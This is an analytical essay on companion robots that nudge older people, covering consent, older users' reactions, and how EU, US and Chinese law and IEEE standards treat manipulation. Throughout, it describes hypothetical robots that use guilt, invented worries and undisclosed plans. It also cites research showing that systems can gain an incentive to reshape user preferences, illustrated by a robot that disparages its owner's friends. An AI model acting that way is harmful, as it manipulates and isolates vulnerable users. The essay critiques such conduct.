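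A companion robot might do better because it can adapt to its owner. Suppose a reminder to drink has two wordings, each suited to a different half of owners. The wording that suits an owner makes them 10 percentage points more likely to drink, and the other irritates them into being 8 points less likely. A trial that gave everyone the same wording would find an average gain of 1 point, while a robot that learned which wording suited each owner would produce a gain of 10. These figures are invented, but the two volunteers who tested the Augsburg robot at home did prefer different styles.

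Nobody has shown that a commercial companion achieves anything like this, and owners may stop listening to a companion that talks all day. But trials that send everyone the same letter can't show that a machine that learns from each refusal is harmless.

### Approval before and after

Perhaps the best defence of a nudge is that the person being nudged approves of it. The strength of that defence depends heavily on when she approves and what she is approving of.

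Users who give approval in advance usually approve a goal rather than the methods. A woman who asks for help with her heart pills may not expect the robot to try flattery or guilt. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts who discussed AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. They criticise treating consent as a single event, because one request can set off a long series of steps that the user never sees, and the same permission may mean something different a day later. Asking about every step doesn't work either, since people soon click "yes" without reading, as they do with cookie banners. One suggestion is that the system should ask only when it departs from what the user expects, as a companion robot clearly would if it switched from facts to guilt.

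A robot may even be wrong about what its owner wants. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an older person who misses a dose may have forgotten it, but may also be confused, have side effects or be refusing the drug. Her earlier approval of reminders covers forgetting. If the pills make her dizzy and she has decided to wait until she sees her doctor, a more persuasive reminder is hard paternalism. The robot could instead ask whether she meant to skip the dose.

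An owner's approval seems better informed after she has been nudged than before, because she then knows what the nudging is like, but the robot may have produced that approval. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically and shows that a system which learns to satisfy people can have an incentive to change what satisfies them.

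Suppose a woman rates evenings with her friends at 8 out of 10 and evenings with her robot at 5. For months the robot praises quiet nights in and dwells on her friends' faults, until she rates the friends at 4 and the robot at 7. She now sincerely prefers the robot. Her present tastes justify that preference, but by her old ratings each evening with the robot is three points worse than an evening with her friends. If the company scores the robot by how much she enjoys her evenings with it, its score has risen from 5 to 7.

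Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either gives the system an incentive to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious to be very useful. A ban on all influence over preferences would also forbid a friend from taking a reluctant person to a choir that she comes to love.

Later approval is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger when it matches something the person wanted before the steering began. The woman with the robot can't point to any such earlier wish. Asking owners again after some weeks without the machine might help, though they may miss a companion without approving of its methods.

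### One prompt to stand up

Jenkins and colleagues use an example to show why it matters who benefits from a nudge. An AI system might tell someone to stand up because her vital signs suggest a health risk, which may well be in her interest. But they argue that the same prompt may be exploitative manipulation if its main purpose is to meet an insurer's requirements for its customers' behaviour.

Standing up could do a robot's owner just as much good whether the robot serves her health or her insurer. The robot's purpose matters when her interests and the insurer's conflict. If her hip hurts and she says no, a robot that serves her health has a reason to stop asking, but one that serves the insurer has a reason to continue until she meets the target. She would probably also treat the prompt differently if she knew its source. "Time to stand up" sounds like information about her body, so she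 may obey it despite the pain.

A user's refusal can also be valuable information. Jenkins and colleagues note that when someone declines a suggestion to go for a run, the system may learn something about her physical condition. A woman who agreed to prompts for the sake of her health has not agreed to report her bad days to an insurer. When the robot prompts her to stand up, it could tell her in one short sentence who wants her to do so.

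### What older people say

Most of this debate is about older people but doesn't include them. Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues (2021), in *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company*, interviewed 16 Australians aged 65 to 89 who lived alone, and showed them a short promotional video of ElliQ. Several found the robot "invasive" or "intrusive". One woman, Lisa, called its reminders "nagging" and said "you could feel pushed". Another, Brianne, thought she might want to take an axe to it if it kept interrupting her and telling her what to do.

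Some worried more about decline than annoyance. Jerry, who was 78, had taken on odd jobs at a café to get himself out of the house, and he feared that automated help would make him lazier. Carmen imagined a visitor finding her talking to a robot that was meant to keep her independent, and deciding that she could no longer live by herself. Others felt patronised by the idea that a machine could keep them company.

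Not everyone objected. Beth, who was very lonely, thought ElliQ's chatter would be a comfort: "It breaks the silence of the day." Sarah said she would buy a robot like it, but she also spoke of losing control and didn't want to hand things over to it yet. Coghlan and colleagues found that people who liked their own company tended to like the talking robot least. The participants had only watched an advertisement, and their views might have changed in either direction after a month with the robot.

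People prompted by devices in a simulation raised similar concerns. In *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden*, Pemberton, Mehandjiev and Carter (2026) put 13 people aged 60 to 70 in a virtual smart home. Each tried two of four devices: a voice in the house, a smart speaker, a robot cat and a humanoid robot. The devices interrupted them in the bathroom to say they might be dehydrated, remarked on a lazy Sunday, and brought up how often they went to the toilet. Participants often saw the humanoid and the house as wardens that watched over them and reduced their freedom. One said she would need "a lot of control over how proactive the device is".

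Pemberton and colleagues report that the cat, a playful, pet-like device, made constant monitoring more acceptable, and they recommend that makers let people customise such features. This will encourage makers of companion robots, but it should also worry them, because the cat collected the same information as the warden. Its charm made people less guarded without giving them any better reason to relax.

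People's reactions also depend on what the robot prompts them about. In *Could Robots Help Older People with Age-Related Nutritional Problems?*, a survey of potential users, older people were less likely than younger people to accept reminders to eat and drink, though the two groups differed little over advice on diet. The researchers suggest that a reminder can sound like an order. In *Promising directions for human-robot interactions defined by older adults*, participants readily accepted help with medicine, memory and exercise. They were more doubtful about help with emotional wellness or connecting with others, partly because they worried about their autonomy and privacy. The widower might therefore tolerate a robot mentioning his heart pill but resent it bringing up his sister.

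*Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, a review, found that robots could increase the autonomy of people with cognitive impairment by supporting memory and daily tasks. It also cited concerns that robots might limit users' choices by imposing external control.

Coghlan and colleagues suggest a modest change that would suit many of the people they interviewed. A robot could mention medicine only if the owner had forgotten to take it, and then suggest ways she could remember it herself next time. The robot would speak less often, and if the advice worked, she would eventually stop needing reminders.

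## What laws and standards allow

No law requires companion robots to limit reminders as much as Coghlan and colleagues suggest. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general ban on manipulation by machines, but it prohibits only manipulation that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. American laws on companion chatbots mostly require operators to tell users that they are talking to software and to respond to signs of suicide risk. Engineers have worked on a technical standard for nudging for nine years and have not finished it.

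### What the AI Act bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act forbids companies to sell or use an AI system that harms people by manipulating them. The ban applies only when three conditions all hold. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. This must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

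The main guide to these conditions is the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. The Commission adopted the final version, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), that July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

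The Commission defines the techniques because the Act does not. Subliminal techniques include images too brief to notice and sounds too quiet to hear consciously. Purposefully manipulative techniques influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, often by exploiting a bias or a moment of weakness. The Commission's examples include background sound or images that alter a user's mood, which is close to what the speaker does in the widower's kitchen. Deceptive techniques give people false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice.

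Recital 29, one of the Act's explanatory passages, covers hidden techniques and also those that people notice but cannot control or resist, so an open guilt trip could qualify. The manipulation does not have to be intentional, despite the word "purposefully". According to the European Commission, the ban can cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. A robot that counted how often people said yes, and learned from this to use guilt, could therefore meet this condition. A maker has a defence if the behaviour was incidental and the maker took appropriate precautions.

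The distortion has to be substantial, but an authority need not prove that it happened, only that the technique could change the decision of an average person in the group it targets. Where a system tailors its manipulation to one user, the authority may consider that user instead. This matters for companions because a remark that has no effect on the widower's neighbour may work very well on him. The Commission adds that to make an informed decision, people need some understanding of how the system may affect their behaviour, and few owners of a learning robot have that.

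Harm is the hardest condition to meet. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people suffer it and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally not serious enough. Psychological harm can count even if it builds up slowly, as with a companion app that makes users so dependent that some become suicidal. An app that keeps people engaged for longer merely because it is appealing is outside the ban unless it is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Delaying a user's goodbye once would clearly not cause enough harm, but doing so for several years might if the user had given up other company. Somebody would still have to show that the app caused the harm.

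Article 5(1)(b) gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. For them, an authority does not have to show that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision, but it still has to show that significant harm is likely. The Commission gives as one example a robot that exploits older people's vulnerable situation and forces them into activities against their will, seriously damaging their mental health. It stresses that the provision does not affect assistive robots in general. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this provision because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may breach Article 5(1)(a).

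The ban covers makers and the organisations that use their products, such as care homes. A son who sets up a robot for his father privately has no duties under it, but the robot's maker does. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold for the ban is high and that some of its elements are highly subjective.

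### Hidden steering that does good

The European Commission's guidelines fairly clearly place hidden but harmless steering outside the ban. In one example, the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to live more healthily and stop smoking. Quitting may be unpleasant, but the Commission regards the discomfort as temporary, unavoidable and outweighed by the benefit to users' health. The example does not require users to know about the technique or agree to it.

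The ban's requirement of significant harm fits awkwardly with the Commission's explanation that the ban exists to protect people's autonomy and stop AI from reducing them to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". A smoker who never learns why he stopped has lost some control over his own life, as Susser and colleagues would point out. The ban does not cover that loss unless it counts as a significant harm.

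The ban can apply even when an AI system's maker means well. The Commission gives the hypothetical example of a well-being chatbot that is meant to keep users healthy but exploits some users' vulnerabilities, leading them to exercise without rest or water. If a heart attack is a foreseeable result and the maker has not taken suitable precautions, the ban applies.

Recital 29 says the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, including psychological treatment and physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards such as explicit consent. Carnegie Mellon's robot for injured hands would fit this exception well if its patients agreed to the false display. A legal representative may also consent for a patient, so a guardian could accept a technique that a person with dementia would have refused when well.

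Somewhat oddly, a clinic that relies on the medical exception should have consent, while the maker of the smoking chatbot needs no exception and so, under this part of the Act, no consent. *Prohibitions on manipulation and persuasion*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that companies might interpret therapeutic purposes too broadly or put therapeutic claims in their terms of service to justify manipulation. Most mental health apps have no clinical validation. A company that advertises its companion as a remedy for loneliness could easily claim a therapeutic purpose.

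### Amendments and enforcement

The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 5 to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but left the ban on manipulation unchanged. The new bans began to apply on 2 December 2026. In its announcement that day, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission treated the 2025 guidelines as still current. The original bans have applied since February 2025, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

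The amendments also affect who would investigate a companion system. As Cooley explains, the EU's AI Office now supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for some sectors. A complaint about ChatGPT would therefore go to the AI Office, while a complaint about another company's doll that runs on ChatGPT would normally go to a national authority.

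No authority seems to have announced a case under the ban on manipulation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October on an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), that investigation concerns AI agents that hacked other firms, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers it. Data protection law has had more effect on companion apps so far. Mills' *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (2026) mentions a €5 million Italian fine against Replika, one of the apps that pressed users to stay.

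The European Commission has also proposed replacing the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. The proposal of 11 November 2026 would turn that law into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty duties for digital businesses, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome its attention to manipulative interfaces and addictive design, but leave open whether it would protect consumers who deal with AI agents. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken a position.

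### Rules written for companion AI

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The operator must also remind users every three hours to take a break, but only if it knows they are minors. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back.

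New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. ElliQ fits this definition fairly well. The operator must tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during a long one. ElliQ looks like a table lamp, so its users hardly need to be told this. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. As enacted, neither state's law has special rules for older users or forbids a companion from pleading with an adult who is trying to leave.

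China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like interactive services in December 2025. The draft told providers not to make dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal, and not to use emotional traps to push people into unreasonable decisions. It required an easy way to leave and a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Providers also had to help older users name an emergency contact, and could not imitate those users' relatives. It is unclear whether the rule on relatives would have covered a doll like Hyodol, which plays a grandchild but does not imitate the user's actual grandchild. The final rules may differ from the draft.

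Europe's nearest equivalent is the EU KIDS Act, a proposal about children that the European Commission made in September 2026. Roeingh (2026) describes it in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* Makers of companions and general chatbots that minors can use would have to keep them from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, the systems could not reuse what a child said in earlier conversations unless safety required it.

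Roeingh gives the example of a companion that tells a child it missed them and will always be there. Each message seems harmless, but months of them may lead the child to rely on the companion at the expense of other people. He argues that the proposal does not make clear when attachment becomes dependency or expressly address how developers train the models.

Hyodol tells 80-year-olds much the same thing, and the proposal would do nothing for them. Extending it to adults unchanged would not work well, because forgetting yesterday's conversation would make it harder for a robot to foster dependence but would also keep it from remembering that its owner's new pills made her dizzy.

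### A standard for nudging, nine years in draft

In June 2017 IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also publishes technical standards, approved a project, P7008, to write a standard on nudging. The approval document, IEEE's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017), defined nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This is much broader than the usual meaning, since it covers both a plain request to eat lunch and a lie. The standard was to describe typical nudges, existing and possible, and relate them to benefits such as health and well-being. IEEE expected about 30 people to work on it and the work to finish by August 2019.

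In August 2026, IEEE still listed its *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* as a draft. Its current scope no longer mentions a description of typical nudges. It covers systems that "adaptively influence behavior by subtle means" and requires organisations to follow set processes for designing, monitoring and evaluating them. Organisations must also produce records as evidence that they took adequate steps to prevent harm.

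The change makes sense for systems that learn, because a language model can invent a nudge that isn't in any catalogue. Good records could also help outsiders answer questions they can't answer now, such as whether ElliQ's software gives more weight to a user's yes or to her goals. The European Commission encourages companies to follow industry standards to help prevent significant harm, so a finished P7008 might help a maker show that it had been careful.

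But a company can follow a process conscientiously and still choose a bad nudge. It might record why it chose a line that makes people feel guilty, who reviewed the choice and how much lunch people ate afterwards. The word "subtle" could also exclude nagging. Members of the working group have described stricter principles, including that users should opt in and be able to find out who is nudging them. It is unclear from the published scope whether the standard will require either.

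IEEE's broader guidance, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), allows a machine that expresses emotion to deceive someone for that person's benefit, but not for the machine's own. It mentions care for older people as a possible case. The designer has to provide a reasonable justification, and an outside authority such as a licensing body should certify it. The guidance also calls for openness about whom a nudge is meant to benefit and whether it involves deception or manipulation.

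Outside certification would improve on Shim and Arkin's similar rule because the company would no longer be the only judge of whether its lie was kind. An inspector could ask whether the company had tried an honest method first. But the guidance is voluntary, and no regulator seems to certify companion robots this way.

### Three ways of urging lunch

Suppose the widower lives in the EU and his robot urges him to eat. It might ask him openly, falsely tell him that his sister is worried, or follow an undisclosed plan with the speaker and the fridge. The table covers cases where he comes to no significant harm.

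| | Open request | Invented worry | Undisclosed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's ban on manipulation | Does not apply | Deceptive, but not banned | Probably manipulative, but not banned |
| AI Act's disclosure duty | He must know that he is dealing with AI | The same | The same, with no duty to reveal the plan |
| EU consumer law | No objection | Applies if the lie could affect a purchase | Applies if the plan could affect a purchase |
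| EU data protection law | The company must use his data fairly and openly | The same | It must also be open about how the devices share his data |
| *Ethically Aligned Design* (voluntary) | No objection | Needs a justification and outside certification | The company should disclose who benefits and any manipulation |

So none of the three is banned if the only result is that he eats some soup. The disclosure duty, which Cooley dates from August 2026, adds little, because it requires only that people know they are dealing with AI, and he can already see that he is dealing with a robot. The labels that protected people in the DISARM experiment revealed the tactic and the aim, but the duty doesn't require disclosing either.

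Consumer law does not require significant harm, but it concerns the decisions people make as customers. If the robot invented the sister's worry to sell him soup, the lie could well be unlawful, but consumer law would probably not apply if the robot told the same lie to make him eat soup he had already bought.

Data protection law is the most promising way to challenge a plan that is hidden from the user. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that companies must not use personal data in unexpected or misleading ways. A man who told his speaker which songs he liked would hardly expect a planner to use them to make him more willing to eat lunch. But a company could satisfy much of this law by explaining the data sharing in a privacy notice that he never reads.

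The AI Act's ban could apply to more serious versions of these cases. If the robot repeated its story every evening until he was too worried to sleep, the harm might well become significant, especially for a frail man. It might well do so too if the planner kept him at home and away from his friends for years. The open request could also become unlawful if the robot pressed him so hard and often that he could no longer resist, and his health suffered.

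### Whether a ban should require harm

Defenders of the harm threshold can argue that much more would be illegal without it. A company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover would have to be sure that a cheerful voice or a well-timed reminder was not manipulative, even though philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is. Harm is a clearer test for courts. The European Commission argues that such severe penalties are a reason to interpret the ban narrowly. The threshold also allows products that many users would welcome, such as the chatbot for smokers.

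Critics can reply that harm from this kind of product is hard to prove because there are few controlled trials. The widower also can't complain about a plan he doesn't know exists. The Commission allows small harms to be counted together when they are frequent or affect many people, but an authority would still have to link them to the product.

The threshold also largely lets the company decide what is good for the user. Hardly anyone disputes that quitting smoking is healthy, but it is much less certain whether the widower should call his sister. If the company steers him into a miserable call, the harm will probably be too slight to meet the threshold.

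These are good reasons to keep the threshold for a ban that carries very large fines, but not to let companies keep harmless steering secret. Lawmakers could require a companion's maker to tell users what the companion is steering them towards, what general methods it uses and which other devices are involved, whether or not anyone has come to harm. A maker whose robot just asks people to eat would have almost nothing more to disclose. The maker of the smoking chatbot would have to ask smokers whether they wanted subliminal help, and many might well say yes.
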